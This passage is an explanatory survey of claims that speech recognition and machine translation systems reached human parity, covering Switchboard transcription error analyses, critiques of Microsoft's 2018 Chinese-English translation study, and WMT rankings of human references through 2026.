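The consortium took its figures from a 2003 NIST test of about 76,000 words, and IBM also ran its 2017 system on that test. The system's error rate was 8.0%, between the consortium's figures for careful and quick work. The comparison is rough, because IBM scored its system against the official reference and the consortium compared transcripts with each other. Still, it suggests that in March 2017 a leading system was about as accurate as people working quickly, but clearly less accurate than people working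 carefully. Xiong and colleagues remarked in 2016 that most of their training transcripts came from quick transcription, so their system agreed with the test's reference better than quick transcribers agreed with each other.

Other human baselines are further apart still. NIST's *ASR Metrics* gives an error rate of 10.3% for the human-written closed captions in one collection of news broadcasts. Lippmann describes an experiment in which people transcribed business news read aloud. Individual listeners averaged a 1.9% error rate, but a majority vote among three listeners reduced it to 0.5%. In a similar experiment, a vote halved the error rate. Lippmann used the majority-vote result as the human figure for one of these tests and the individual average for the other, and gave reasons for both. Machines were so far behind in 1997 that either choice led to the same conclusion.

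Stolcke and Droppo ask how much human effort the comparison should allow, since one could always hire more transcribers or let them discuss the hard passages. There may be no general answer. A company that wants to replace its transcription service needs to know how accurate that service normally is, which is what Microsoft measured. A scientist who wants to know whether a machine can understand everything a person can should prefer IBM's figure, or an even stricter one.

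### Different errors at the same rate

Microsoft's people and machine had nearly the same error rate in 2016, but this doesn't mean that they produced the same kind of transcript. Xiong and colleagues broke the rates down by type of error, as a percentage of the words in the reference:

| Type of error | Switchboard, people | Switchboard, machine | CallHome, people | CallHome, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
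| Substitutions | 2.6% | 3.3% | 4.1% | 6.5% |
| Deletions | 2.7% | 1.8% | 6.5% | 3.3% |
| Insertions | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

More than half of the human transcribers' errors on CallHome were missing words, while the machine more often wrote wrong ones. If we count only substitutions and insertions, the errors that put a wrong word in the transcript, the human error rate was 4.8% on CallHome and 3.3% on Switchboard, compared with 7.9% and 4.0% for the machine. So when omissions are excluded, the machine did worse than the same transcribers on the recordings for which Microsoft claimed parity.

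Xiong and colleagues suggest that human transcribers may leave out words because they prefer not to guess or because they have to work fast. The omissions are therefore partly a choice, and an employer could probably reduce them by asking for every word. IBM's instructions and extra listening seem to have reduced them on CallHome.

Using the same transcripts, Stolcke and Droppo first asked whether people and machines had trouble with the same speakers. The correlation between human and machine error rates was 0.65 across the Switchboard speakers and 0.73 across the CallHome speakers. Two of the machine's CallHome error rates were extreme, at 37.5% and 64.7%. In both cases, a second person spoke briefly on someone else's end of the line, but the machine assumed that each end had only one speaker. Without these two results, the CallHome correlation rose to 0.80.

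The most frequent errors were also alike. Both the people and the machine mostly got short words wrong, writing "is" for "was" or "the" for "a", and dropping "I", "it" and "and". The clear exception, which Microsoft later fixed, was that the machine often wrote an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh" in place of a hesitation. It did this 45 times on CallHome and 29 times on Switchboard, while the people did it five times on CallHome and four times on Switchboard.

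A speaker says "uh" to keep their turn and "uh-huh" to tell the other person to go on. Stolcke and Droppo think people rarely confuse the two because people keep track of who is trying to speak. The year before, Xiong and colleagues had suggested that the machine confused them because the quick transcripts used for training were inconsistent about these sounds. Both explanations could be right. On CallHome, the confusion added only about 0.2 percentage points to the machine's error rate.

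However, lists of frequent errors make any two transcribers look similar, because short words are also the most common words in English. *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription* (Mansfield, Ng and colleagues, 2021) used Microsoft's transcripts to compare the errors in each class of words with how often speakers used that class. On CallHome, the machine was 80% more likely than the people to get content words (such as nouns and main verbs) wrong, but the people were more likely to leave them out.

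The largest differences were in what Mansfield and colleagues call conversational words, such as "uh-huh", "um" and "well". The human transcribers missed 8% of these on Switchboard and over 13% on CallHome. On CallHome, the machine missed 65% fewer of these words than they did but misrecognised 81% more.

Most readers of a transcript won't miss an "uh-huh", and many would prefer it left out. But Mansfield and colleagues argue that listeners use such words to take turns and to follow a speaker's self-corrections, often without noticing them. A machine that has to hold a conversation would need to recognize all of these words, so it might need a lower error rate than a professional transcriber's.

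Mansfield and colleagues also couldn't reproduce Microsoft's error rates. Averaging over speakers on Switchboard, Stolcke and Droppo had got 6.1% for the machine and 6.2% for the people, while Mansfield and colleagues got 6.9% and 7.0% from the same transcripts. They attributed the difference to cleaning rules that the earlier researchers had not described in detail. For example, Mansfield and colleagues kept contractions as single words, which cut the reference from about 21,400 words to about 20,200. The machine and the people stayed close together, but the change of rules raised both error rates by about 0.8 percentage points, roughly the gap between the two human figures for Switchboard, 5.9% and 5.1%. Comparing a new machine with either of those figures therefore requires the old rules.

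### Could people tell the transcripts apart?

Stolcke and Droppo also ran an informal version of the Turing test at a 2017 speech technology conference in New Orleans. They showed visitors one utterance at a time, with the reference, the human transcript and the machine's transcript side by side. They used only utterances in which the human and machine transcripts differed and at least one had an error. They highlighted the differences and asked visitors which of the two came from a person. Most visitors had some background in speech processing, and the researchers had told them about the machine's trouble with "uh-huh".

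The visitors were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%. If they had been guessing, they would have done at least that well about 12% of the time, so the result doesn't show that they could tell the difference. It doesn't rule that out either, because it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 48% to 58%.

The design also made the task difficult. Visitors saw only one utterance at a time and couldn't listen to the recording, because the audio playback had technical problems. A single line with a missing "and" gives a visitor little evidence. With two complete CallHome transcripts, she could count the missing words, and the transcript with about twice as many would usually be the human one. The experiment does show that the machine's errors were not obviously silly. Even specialists couldn't reliably identify the machine by looking for nonsense, though Stolcke and Droppo had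 thought it might write more nonsense than people, who understand what they hear.

Mansfield and colleagues later found a possible reason. When the machine substituted one phrase for another, its version tended to be more predictable than what the speaker had said, and this tendency was stronger than in the human transcripts. They caution that they measured predictability with a program similar to the one inside the speech recogniser, which may have exaggerated the effect. If the effect is real, machine errors would often read naturally, and a reader without the recording might not notice them.

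### The errors that matter

None of these comparisons measures how much damage an error does. In IBM's best human transcript of CallHome, the transcriber left out "not" thirteen times, which puts it among the ten words omitted most often. Some of these omissions may come from the way the scoring program splits contractions, so that hearing "can" instead of "can't" counts as leaving out "not", but that mistake would still reverse the meaning of the sentence. The same transcriber used another spelling of the name or nickname "Bentsy" ten times, and each counted as one error, the same as a missing "not".

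Saon and colleagues list only the ten most frequent deletions, and the tenth on the machine's list occurred eighteen times. The machine could therefore have omitted "not" more often than the person did, or never. The published tables don't show which of them preserved the meaning of sentences better.

Zayats and colleagues found that human transcribers were less likely to make mistakes on words that carry more information. They compared a human transcript of a large part of the Switchboard recordings, about 1.3 million words, with a careful human correction of it. The two versions differed on about 5% of the words. Errors were more common where speakers repeated or corrected themselves, as when one said "the whole the whole thing" and the transcriber wrote "the whole whole thing".

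A fairer measure would count a lost "not" more heavily than a lost "the", but someone would have to decide how much more, and a lawyer and a journalist might choose different weights. Word error rate weights all words equally, which avoids that disagreement but is itself a rather odd choice.

### When the reference changes

Everything so far assumes that the reference transcripts are correct. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) hired a professional linguist to check the Switchboard references against the recordings. Most of the corrections restored contractions that speakers had used, because a script supplied with the test had written out every contraction in full.

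They rescored the output of a later IBM research system, which had a published error rate of 4.3%. Its error rate was 4.63% with the original files and 4.39% with newer NIST lists of equivalent words. The rate fell to 2.72% with the corrected references, and to 2.30% after further changes to the rules, mostly for hesitations and acknowledgements. The measured error rate had halved although the system's output was the same. An uncorrected reference can also hide real progress, because a better system still loses points wherever the reference is wrong.

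The changes did not lower every system's error rate equally. Under the original rules, Amazon's commercial service had an error rate of 8.25% and Microsoft's had 8.62%. As Faria and colleagues changed the rules step by step, the lead switched three times, and Microsoft's service ended with the lower rate, 4.50% against Amazon's 5.01%.

Faria and colleagues did not rescore the transcribers from 2016 and 2017, so it isn't clear how those people would have done against the corrected references. They did buy transcripts from commercial services in early 2022. Rev.com's human transcribers had an error rate of 4.84%. TranscribeMe's word-for-word transcript, at $2.75 a minute, had an error rate of 4.33%, while its "first draft", at $0.79 a minute, had one of 12.95%. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because the first draft didn't label the speakers and needed a different method. Paid human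 transcribers at TranscribeMe produced both versions, and the error rate of Microsoft's automatic service fell between the two.

IBM's research system beat every human service by at least about two percentage points. But it received the recordings already cut into utterances, most of the speakers were in its training data, and its developers had adjusted its settings on the test itself. The services were ordinary commercial ones, without the repeated listening that IBM had paid for in 2017. The result is good evidence that a research system had passed normal professional work on these recordings by 2022, but weaker evidence about the most careful human work.

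Faria and colleagues propose a second measure, precision, which is the share of the words in a transcript that are correct. It ignores missing words. TranscribeMe's first draft has a precision of 0.973 and the expensive version has 0.975, so nearly all of the first draft's extra errors were omissions.

The choice between the two measures also changes the ranking. By word error rate, Microsoft's automatic service was slightly better than Rev.com's human transcribers, with 4.50% against 4.84%. By precision, it was worse than all four human transcripts, with 0.964 against at least 0.972. IBM's research system, with a precision of 0.981, was better than the humans on both measures. Precision has its own weakness, because a transcript of one correct word gets a perfect score.

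## Why did the first claims of human parity in translation not hold up?

In March 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. By August, two other groups had tested the same translations and found that the professionals' were better. Microsoft had published its translations and ratings, so both groups could use the same texts and change only how people judged them.

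### Microsoft's test

Hassan and colleagues took their sentences from the 2017 Chinese-to-English test set of WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, whose shared task ranks translation systems by human evaluation. The set has 2,001 sentences of news. They thought WMT's English reference was poor, so they paid a translation company for a new one and told its translators not to use online translation services. They also paid people to correct the output of Google Translate.

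The raters were bilingual crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. They saw one Chinese sentence at a time with one English translation, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. WMT calls this method direct assessment. The researchers included some deliberately damaged translations and excluded workers who failed to notice them. They also put everyone's scores on a common scale before testing for differences, because some people rate more generously than others.

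| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best system | 69.0 |
| New human translation | 68.5 |
| Google Translate, corrected by people | 67.3 |
| Best system at WMT 2017 | 62.3 |
| WMT's own reference | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public service, October 2017 | 56.0 |
| Google Translate, October 2017 | 54.1 |

The half-point gap between the first two rows is not statistically significant, so the system met the researchers' statistical definition of human parity.

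These averages come from one sample of sentences, which the workers rated in three separate rounds. Hassan and colleagues also tried three other samples, and in each the new human translation scored higher than this system, by 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points, though none of these gaps was significant either. If the two translations had been equally good, the human one would have come out ahead in all three samples one time in eight. So the pattern doesn't prove much, but it is what one would expect if the professionals were slightly better.

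### Why a missing difference is not equality

Suppose an experimenter collects 500 ratings of human translations and 500 of machine translations, and the ratings in each group have a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the gap between the two averages is then

25 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 1.58 points,

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times as far on each side, or about ±3.1 points. If the machine is really 2 points worse, the measured gap will usually fall somewhere between 1 point in the machine's favour and 5 points in the human's. It counts as significant only if it is larger than 3.1, which happens in about 24% of such experiments. In the other 76% the machine reaches parity under Microsoft's definition, although it is worse.

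With 5,000 ratings per side, the interval shrinks to about ±1 point, and the experimenter detects the same 2-point gap 98% of the time. This makes parity an awkward milestone, since a machine producing the same translations is far less likely to reach it in the larger experiment.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims equality. The experimenter sets a margin in advance, the largest gap that would not matter, and may claim equivalence only if the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. Usually this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. With 500 ratings per side, the interval is ±2.6 points, so nobody could show equivalence within 2 points even if the two averages were identical. With 5,000 per side, it is ±0.8, and the test would succeed if the averages were no more than about 1.2 points apart.

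Statistics can't settle what margin is small enough to count as parity, so somebody has to decide. One reasonable choice would be the usual gap between two professional translators. Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft did not set a margin. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, point out that the word "parity" may make readers expect evidence of equivalence, which Microsoft's definition does not require.

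The calculation above also treats each rating as independent evidence, but many of Microsoft's ratings were of the same sentences. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2019) found from the published data that the 1,629 usable ratings of Microsoft's best system in the main comparison covered only 181 different sentences. Three workers had rated each sentence in each of three rounds. Nine ratings give a good idea of how well the system translated that sentence, but no information about the other 1,820 sentences in the test set. For this reason, WMT uses the number of different sentences as its sample size.

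Even the full test set would not have been very large. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) reports that an English-to-German test with 2,000 sentences has about a 75% chance of detecting a one-point difference between two systems' BLEU scores. BLEU is an automatic metric that counts the short runs of words a translation shares with a human reference.

### Source texts that had already been translated

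About half of WMT's Chinese sentences had been translated from English. WMT wanted one test set for both directions, so it took some news articles in Chinese and some in English and had each group translated into the other language. Microsoft used the Chinese side as its source, so its system and its hired translators were translating 1,000 of the sentences back into English.

Translated text tends to be simpler and more explicit than original writing, so it should be easier for a machine to translate. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) checked for this difference by dividing the number of different words in each half by its total number of words. In samples of equal length, the ratio was 13% higher for the articles originally written in Chinese.

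The Chinese translations were also often faulty. One English headline was "An open, industrial loft in DTLA gets a cozy makeover" (DTLA is downtown Los Angeles). The Chinese version has a grammatical mistake that makes the loft carry out the makeover. Microsoft's hired translator turned this into "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA", while the machine produced "DTLA's open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover". Two professional translators both preferred the machine's English version. Toral and colleagues suspect that the human version came from an inexperienced translator or from poorly corrected machine output.

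Graham and colleagues split Microsoft's own ratings by the language in which each article was written:

| Translation | Written in Chinese (92 sentences) | Written in English (89 sentences) | All 181 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human translation | 67.1 | 70.0 | 68.5 |
| Microsoft's best system | 64.3 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| WMT's own reference | 61.1 | 63.0 | 62.0 |

The tie in the last column averages a 2.8-point human lead on articles originally written in Chinese and a 3.8-point machine lead on articles originally written in English and then translated into Chinese.

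The bottom row is even stranger. These articles were written in English, so WMT's reference is the journalist's original text, yet the crowd workers rated it nearly 11 points below the machine's version. They were probably following their instructions, since the Chinese translation had drifted from the original and the machine's version matched the Chinese more closely. But if original news text scores below a machine's reconstruction of it, the scores for this half of the test are hard to read as a comparison with human translators. They also weaken Microsoft's second claim, that its system was significantly better than non-professional translations, because that claim rests on the WMT reference.

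Toral and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to all of Microsoft's ratings, including those from the three other samples. The model accounted for sentence length and for differences between sentences and between raters. On the articles written in Chinese, the human translation was significantly better than the machine's, so Microsoft's own ratings contradict its claim of parity once the articles written in English are left out.

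Most WMT tests of the time had the same flaw. Graham and colleagues found that nearly all the systems entered in 2017 and 2018 scored higher on the half of the test whose source text was itself a translation. The average advantage was smallest for Russian-to-English (1.7 points) and largest for English-to-Latvian (18 points). For Chinese-to-English, it was 3.6 points. *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (Zhang and Toral, 2019) found inflated scores across 17 translation directions, with the largest effects where machine translation was weakest.

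The flaw mattered less when WMT ranked only machines, because it raised nearly all their scores and usually changed their order only slightly. It matters much more when machines are compared with a person. In Microsoft's data, the human translation gained about 3 points from the easier half, while the machine gained more than 9.

### Sentences and whole articles

Microsoft's workers saw sentences one at a time and in random order. This suited Microsoft's system, which also translated each sentence in isolation, but it hid part of what a human translator does. Läubli and colleagues therefore asked professional translators to compare the human and machine versions, sometimes as single sentences and sometimes as whole articles. The researchers used only articles originally written in Chinese.

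Four of the professionals saw the Chinese and chose the more accurate translation. Another four saw only the English and chose the more fluent one. They could also declare a tie:

| Question and text shown | Chose human | Tie | Chose machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 41.4% | 9.1% | 49.5% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 52.0% | 11.0% | 37.0% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 51.0% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
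| Fluency, whole articles | 49.5% | 28.5% | 22.0% |

When the professionals judged the accuracy of single sentences, they had no significant preference between the human and machine translations, which agrees with Microsoft's result. When they judged the accuracy of whole articles, they chose the human version in 104 of the 178 comparisons that weren't ties. If they had been choosing at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time.

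Judging sentences one at a time hid inconsistencies in the machine's translations, such as those in an article about a Chinese app for getting badly parked cars moved. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. Within six sentences, the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Any one of these names might seem acceptable in a sentence on its own. In another article, the machine wrote about the "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" and, one sentence later, the "2016 Python Cultural Festival". A reader who sees only the second sentence and can't read Chinese can't tell that "Python" is a mistranslation of the Hong Kong festival's name.

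The fluency results surprised the researchers because fluency was supposed to be this type of system's strong point. The professionals preferred the human English even in single sentences. Microsoft had asked its workers only about accuracy, so its test could not have revealed this weakness. Läubli and colleagues do not conclude that the machine was better at accuracy than at fluency, since most of the accuracy raters were native Chinese speakers, who may have been more tolerant of English that followed the Chinese closely.

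The experiment's comparison between sentences and articles has a weakness. Some raters had been given sentences from articles they also rated, so the researchers discarded half of the sentence ratings. The accuracy figures therefore come from two people for sentences and four for articles, and some of the difference between the figures could reflect the raters' different tastes. This is less worrying because Läubli and colleagues report the same tendency within single raters.

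### Professional and amateur raters

Toral and colleagues suspected that crowd workers were too lenient. They recruited two professional translators and three Chinese researchers in language technology who had no training in translation. All five ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations side by side. They read the sentences in order and could see the Chinese sentences before and after each one.

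The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a method developed for games and similar to Elo. For articles written in Chinese, the professionals' rankings gave the human translation a rating of 2.25 and Microsoft's 1.20, a significant difference. The amateurs' rankings gave 1.32 and 0.94, and this difference was not significant. If only amateurs had ranked the translations, the system would have reached parity again, even with original Chinese articles and some context.

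The professionals also agreed with each other more often than the amateurs did. Toral and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.25 for the professionals and 0.13 for the amateurs. If chance alone would produce agreement in a third of the comparisons, the professionals agreed about 50% of the time and the amateurs about 42%. So even professionals often disagreed about which of two translations was better.

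Two professionals are a small sample, and the amateurs were not like the people Microsoft had hired. Expertise alone is also not enough to reveal the gap, since the professionals in the experiment by Läubli and colleagues saw no significant difference in accuracy between human and machine translations of single sentences.

When Toral and colleagues included the articles originally written in English, their five raters still ranked the human translation significantly higher overall. Translated source texts therefore can't be the only reason their results differed from Microsoft's.

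### A second professional translation

Läubli, Toral and several others joined forces two years later in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation*. They bought another translation of the Chinese articles from a different company, whose service included a final check by a native English speaker. A bilingual member of the team then marked the errors in 150 sentences, without knowing which version came from where. The table gives the number of sentences that had at least one error of each type:

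| Error | Microsoft's hired translators | Second company | Microsoft's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| Missing word | 37 | 69 | 56 |
| Name | 16 | 19 | 30 |
| Word order | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| Any error | 81 | 103 | 118 |

The machine translation had errors in significantly more sentences than the one by Microsoft's hired translators. The second company's translation fell in between, mainly because it left things out. For instance, in an article about meetings between executives of Apple and the Chinese retailer Suning, the translators omitted that the meetings were recent. The researchers suspect that the final check improved the English at the expense of the content.

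Error counts also depend on the judge. Hassan and colleagues had checked 500 of their system's sentences against nearly the same list of errors and found wrong words in under 8% of them, compared with 57% in the later count. The later sentences all came from Chinese originals and the annotator could see the context, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap. The second annotator was probably much stricter. Since the same person marked all three versions blind, the comparison between them is still fair, but neither percentage is a reliable estimate of the system's true error rate.

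The team also asked professional translators to compare the versions in pairs. When judging whole articles for accuracy, they preferred the work of Microsoft's hired translators to the second company's by 64% to 27%, and to the machine's by a narrower 52% to 37%. They split 50% to 41% between the second company and the machine, a difference that was not statistically significant.

This complicates the refutation, because the machine's accuracy falls within the margin for equivalence if that margin is the gap between two professional translations, as suggested above. If Microsoft had hired the second company, its system might have reached parity on accuracy even with professional raters, whole articles and original Chinese sources. It would still have failed on fluency, because raters preferred the second company's English to the machine's by 61% to 18%.

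### A correction to both sides

Graham and colleagues also criticized the critics' methods. Both groups of critics had used few raters and had asked them to rank translations, a method that WMT had given up partly because raters agreed so little. Läubli and colleagues had also used only 55 articles, so their test had little power, meaning that it was unlikely to detect a real difference. If raters gave the human translation the lower score 47% of the time, humans would have a small but real advantage. A test on 1,500 sentences would detect that advantage in more than 80% of cases, and a test on 55 articles in about 8%.

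Low statistical power is a good reason to distrust a tie between human and machine translation, but the critics had mostly found differences. Low power can't account for those differences, though it makes their size uncertain. In a small experiment, only a large measured gap is statistically significant, so reported gaps tend to be larger than the true ones.

Graham and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a much larger sample. They used only articles written in Chinese and went back to direct assessment by crowd workers. The workers rated each article's sentences in order and then scored the whole article.

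| Translation | Sentence ratings | Article ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's hired translators | 80.3 | 78.9 |
| Google Translate, corrected by people | 76.6 | 77.5 |
| Microsoft's system | 76.5 | 76.0 |
| Different items rated per version | 863–904 | 106–114 |

The human translation was significantly better than the machine's in the sentence ratings. In the article ratings it was still 2.9 points ahead, but none of the differences was significant. Under Microsoft's definition, the system therefore reached parity in the article ratings but not in the sentence ratings, although both came from one experiment with the same workers and translations. Graham and colleagues had expected this, and included the article ratings to show how easily a weak test produces a tie.

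Their result settles whether crowd workers can see the difference between this system and the human translators, which the two earlier re-tests had left open. They can, if they rate enough sentences from original Chinese articles and see them in order. Professional raters make the difference easier to find, but they aren't needed to show that the system fell short of parity.

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* made a narrower claim than its title might suggest. Hassan and colleagues limited it to one test set and one set of human translations. They followed the best practice of the time, and the later corrections were possible only because they released their data. Their literal finding still holds, since the crowd workers' accuracy scores for the machine and human translations did not differ significantly on that mixture of isolated sentences.

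The paper's abstract describes the system's quality as "at human parity when compared to professional human translations", which was wrong for news originally written in Chinese. The system was still far better than the public translation services of 2017 and about as good as Google's output after people had corrected it. It was also roughly as accurate as one of the two professional translations, though its English was worse.

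### WMT's "super-human" results

In 2018, WMT's raters also gave a system called CUNI-Transformer significantly higher scores than the human translation from English to Czech. The organisers warned against taking this as evidence of parity and said that the evaluation needed updating.

The 2019 evaluation used only texts originally written in the source language. In *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2020) trace this change to their earlier analysis. Raters also now saw each article's sentences in order. Under these rules, the human translation into Czech was significantly better than the same system's. Anyone who had said that machines surpassed humans at English-to-Czech translation in 2018 would have had to withdraw that claim a year later, although the system had not got worse.

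New claims for other languages followed under the improved rules. Barrault, Bojar and colleagues (2019), in *Findings of the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT19)*, report on 18 language pairs, evaluated mainly by human judgement. Ng, Yee and colleagues (2019), in *Facebook FAIR’s WMT19 News Translation Task Submission*, report that Facebook's system ranked first in all four directions it entered. It scored significantly higher than the human translation from English to German and reached parity from English to Russian and from German to English. Facebook AI announced in *Facebook leads WMT translation competition* (2019) that the organisers had declared its English-to-German output superhuman.

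*Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) identified three remaining problems. The raters could not look ahead in the article while they scored a sentence. They were crowd workers and machine translation researchers instead of translators. For German to English, they scored each translation against a human reference instead of the German source.

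Toral took the first twenty articles in each direction, just over 300 sentences, and asked eight translators and six other speakers of both languages to compare the versions. They could see the neighbouring source sentences and open the whole source article.

For English to Russian, the raters' profession made little difference. The translators preferred the human version by 42% to 34% and the non-translators by 46% to 36%. Both differences are significant, so the claim of parity failed with both groups.

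The German-to-English result was more complicated because WMT had two human translations, and used one as the reference while entering the other in the competition. Toral found that the machine's wording was closer to the reference (a BLEU score of 36) than the competing human's was (22). Raters who compare everything with a reference may mark down a translator for choosing different words, and that seems to have happened here. Toral's two translators found the competing human translation significantly better than the reference it had been judged against.

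They also preferred the competing human translation to the machine's, in 325 of the 544 comparisons that weren't ties. They had no significant preference between the reference and the machine translation. The one non-translator significantly preferred the machine translation to both human ones. So Toral could have reported that the same machine translations were worse than a professional's, as good as a professional's or better than two professionals', depending on the choice of human translation and judge.

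Only the English-to-German result held up, and only in a weaker form. The translators chose the human version 36.9% of the time and the machine version 34.9%, while the non-translators chose the machine version 42.3% of the time and the human version 36.7%. Neither difference is significant, so Toral rejects the claim of super-human performance but accepts parity.

Both conclusions, like Microsoft's, rest on the lack of a statistically significant difference. Leaving out ties, the translators chose the human version in 222 of 432 comparisons, or 51%. This is compatible with a true preference from about 47% to 56%, so the machine could have been slightly better than the human or noticeably worse. The non-translators came close to a significant preference for the machine, with a *p*-value of 0.06. With so few sentences, the lack of a significant result does not refute the machine lead that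 WMT had measured, though the translators' nearly even split makes that lead look doubtful.

Toral suggests that parity may also have held up for English to German because the human translation might not have been as good as it could be. There was only one human translation for that direction, so the translators had no second one to compare it with. When Toral asked all eight translators about the texts they had ranked, three replied that the versions were of similar quality and not very good. One thought that machines had produced all of them.

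## Do human translators still come first in the yearly translation tests?

By 2025 WMT had corrected most of the faults that critics found in the first parity claims. It used original source texts and professional raters, who judged each passage in the context of the whole document. The results have still varied from year to year. The human reference usually came first in 2022 and 2023. In 2025 at least one machine did significantly better than the human reference in most language pairs, and in 2026 a human translation had the highest overall average.

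### How WMT ranks translations

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 60 machine systems. Participating teams submitted 36, and the organisers collected translations from the other 24, which were large language models and online translation services. Professional annotators judged the translations in 15 language pairs. The texts included opinion pieces, social media threads, fiction and short video clips, mostly in segments of about 100 words. Human translators worked on the same texts, and WMT ranked their version, the human reference, alongside the machine systems.

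Annotators used one of two methods. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an annotator highlights each error and labels its type and severity. The score is a weighted count of errors, commonly with one penalty point for a minor error and five for a major one. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), which WMT used for all but two of the 2025 language pairs, the annotator highlights errors as minor or major, then chooses a score from 0 to 100 for the segment.

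Suppose a German letter tells a tenant that the landlord will probably return the deposit in March. One translator writes "The landlord will return the deposit in March", and another writes "The landlord will probably return the deposits in the March". If an annotator counts the missing "probably" as a major error and the two slips in English as minor ones, the MQM penalties are 5 and 2, so the second translation ranks higher. With ESA, the same annotator might give the first translation 85 and the second 75 because she thinks a tenant would prefer to read the first. The two methods can therefore rank translations in opposite orders even when the marked errors are the same.

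WMT then ranks the entries by average score and tests which differences are statistically significant. It draws a line in the ranking only where every entry above scored significantly better than every entry below. The entries between two lines form a cluster, and those above the top line are the winning cluster.

Under this rule, a human reference in the winning cluster may still be significantly worse than the best machine. Suppose four entries average 90, 89, 88 and 84 points, and any gap of more than 1.5 points is significant. The entry with 88 points is significantly worse than the one with 90, but the entry with 89 isn't significantly different from either. WMT therefore can't separate the three, and they share the winning cluster. If the human reference is outside the winning cluster, every entry in that cluster scored significantly better than it did.

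Whether a translation belongs to the winning cluster also depends on how precise the ratings are. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that ESA, which WMT began using that year, produced 37% more clusters than the previous method with half as many annotations. A human reference could therefore drop out of the winning cluster because more precise ratings reveal smaller differences, which is also why parity is harder to reach in a larger experiment.

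### The human reference from 2022 to 2025

In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) looked up where the human reference ranked in nine of WMT's MQM evaluations. The table gives two ranks for evaluations that had two human translations.

| Year | Languages | Place of the human reference | Reference segments with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English–German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30.3% |
| 2022 | English–Russian | 1st of 16 | 40.5% |
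| 2022 | English–Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86.2% |
| 2023 | English–German | 1st of 13 | 58.9% |
| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1st of 13 | 30.2% |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 12th of 16 | 86.7% |
| 2024 | English–German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 41.9% |
| 2024 | English–Spanish | 8th of 15 | 18.6% |
| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 31.8% |

The human reference came first in five of the six evaluations from 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three from 2024. If those five first places had been distributed at random among the nine evaluations, there would be about a 5% chance that none fell in 2024.

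However, the count of five out of six depends on WMT having bought two human translations into German in 2022. One came first and the other third, with a machine second. If WMT had bought only the third-place one, the machine would have won and the count would be four.

English–German is the only pair in the table for all three years, so it is the best evidence of a trend. A human translation came first in 2022 and 2023, but in 2024 the better of the two human translations came sixth. Even for this pair, Kim and colleagues compare only ranks, not scores, because WMT changed the raters, the guidelines and the types of text between years.

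First place also becomes harder to win as the number of good machines grows. If a human translator and five machines are all equally good, the human has only a one in six chance of coming first. Over three such evaluations, the human has a 58% chance of never coming first. The same effect had helped IBM's best transcriber, since the highest score in a group is partly luck. The 2024 results would therefore not be surprising if people and several machines were equally good, though places as low as eighth and ninth suggest that some machines were better.

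The top cluster is better evidence than first place, because an entry can share the top cluster without coming first. The human reference was in the top cluster in seven of eleven language pairs in 2024 and six of fifteen in 2025. In the other four pairs in 2024 and the other nine in 2025, at least one machine was significantly better. The 2025 result is less likely to be due to luck among many entries, since one system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat the other models in 14 pairs.

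The drop from seven of eleven pairs in 2024 to six of fifteen in 2025 is weaker evidence of change. If the thirteen places in winning clusters had been spread at random across the 26 pairs, the 2024 pairs would have had seven or more of them about one time in five. The 2025 results are better evidence that machines often beat the reference than that they started doing so after 2024.

### Errors in the human translations

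Annotators also found errors in 18.6% to 86.7% of the segments in the human references. Kim and colleagues report that all nine sets of references contained material that wasn't in the source, and seven contained source words that the translator had left untranslated. Mistakes with names made up 2.6% of the errors in the English–Russian reference and 14.7% in the Hebrew–English one.

A machine that beats such a reference has beaten a translation that contains mistakes, which is still an achievement if professionals usually make them. But the percentages are a poor measure of how good each translator was. The English–Spanish reference had errors in the fewest segments and came eighth, while the 2022 English–Chinese reference had errors in 86.2% of segments and came first. The English–Chinese ratings came from three rounds of annotation, which gave annotators more chances to find errors. Strict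 annotators and long segments would also raise the percentage for both machines and people, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing entries within one evaluation.

### The 2026 results

WMT (2026) announced changes to the test. Raters would compare translations with one another and judge spoken material against the original video instead of a transcript. WMT also encouraged its human translators to post-edit, which means correcting a machine's translation instead of translating from scratch.

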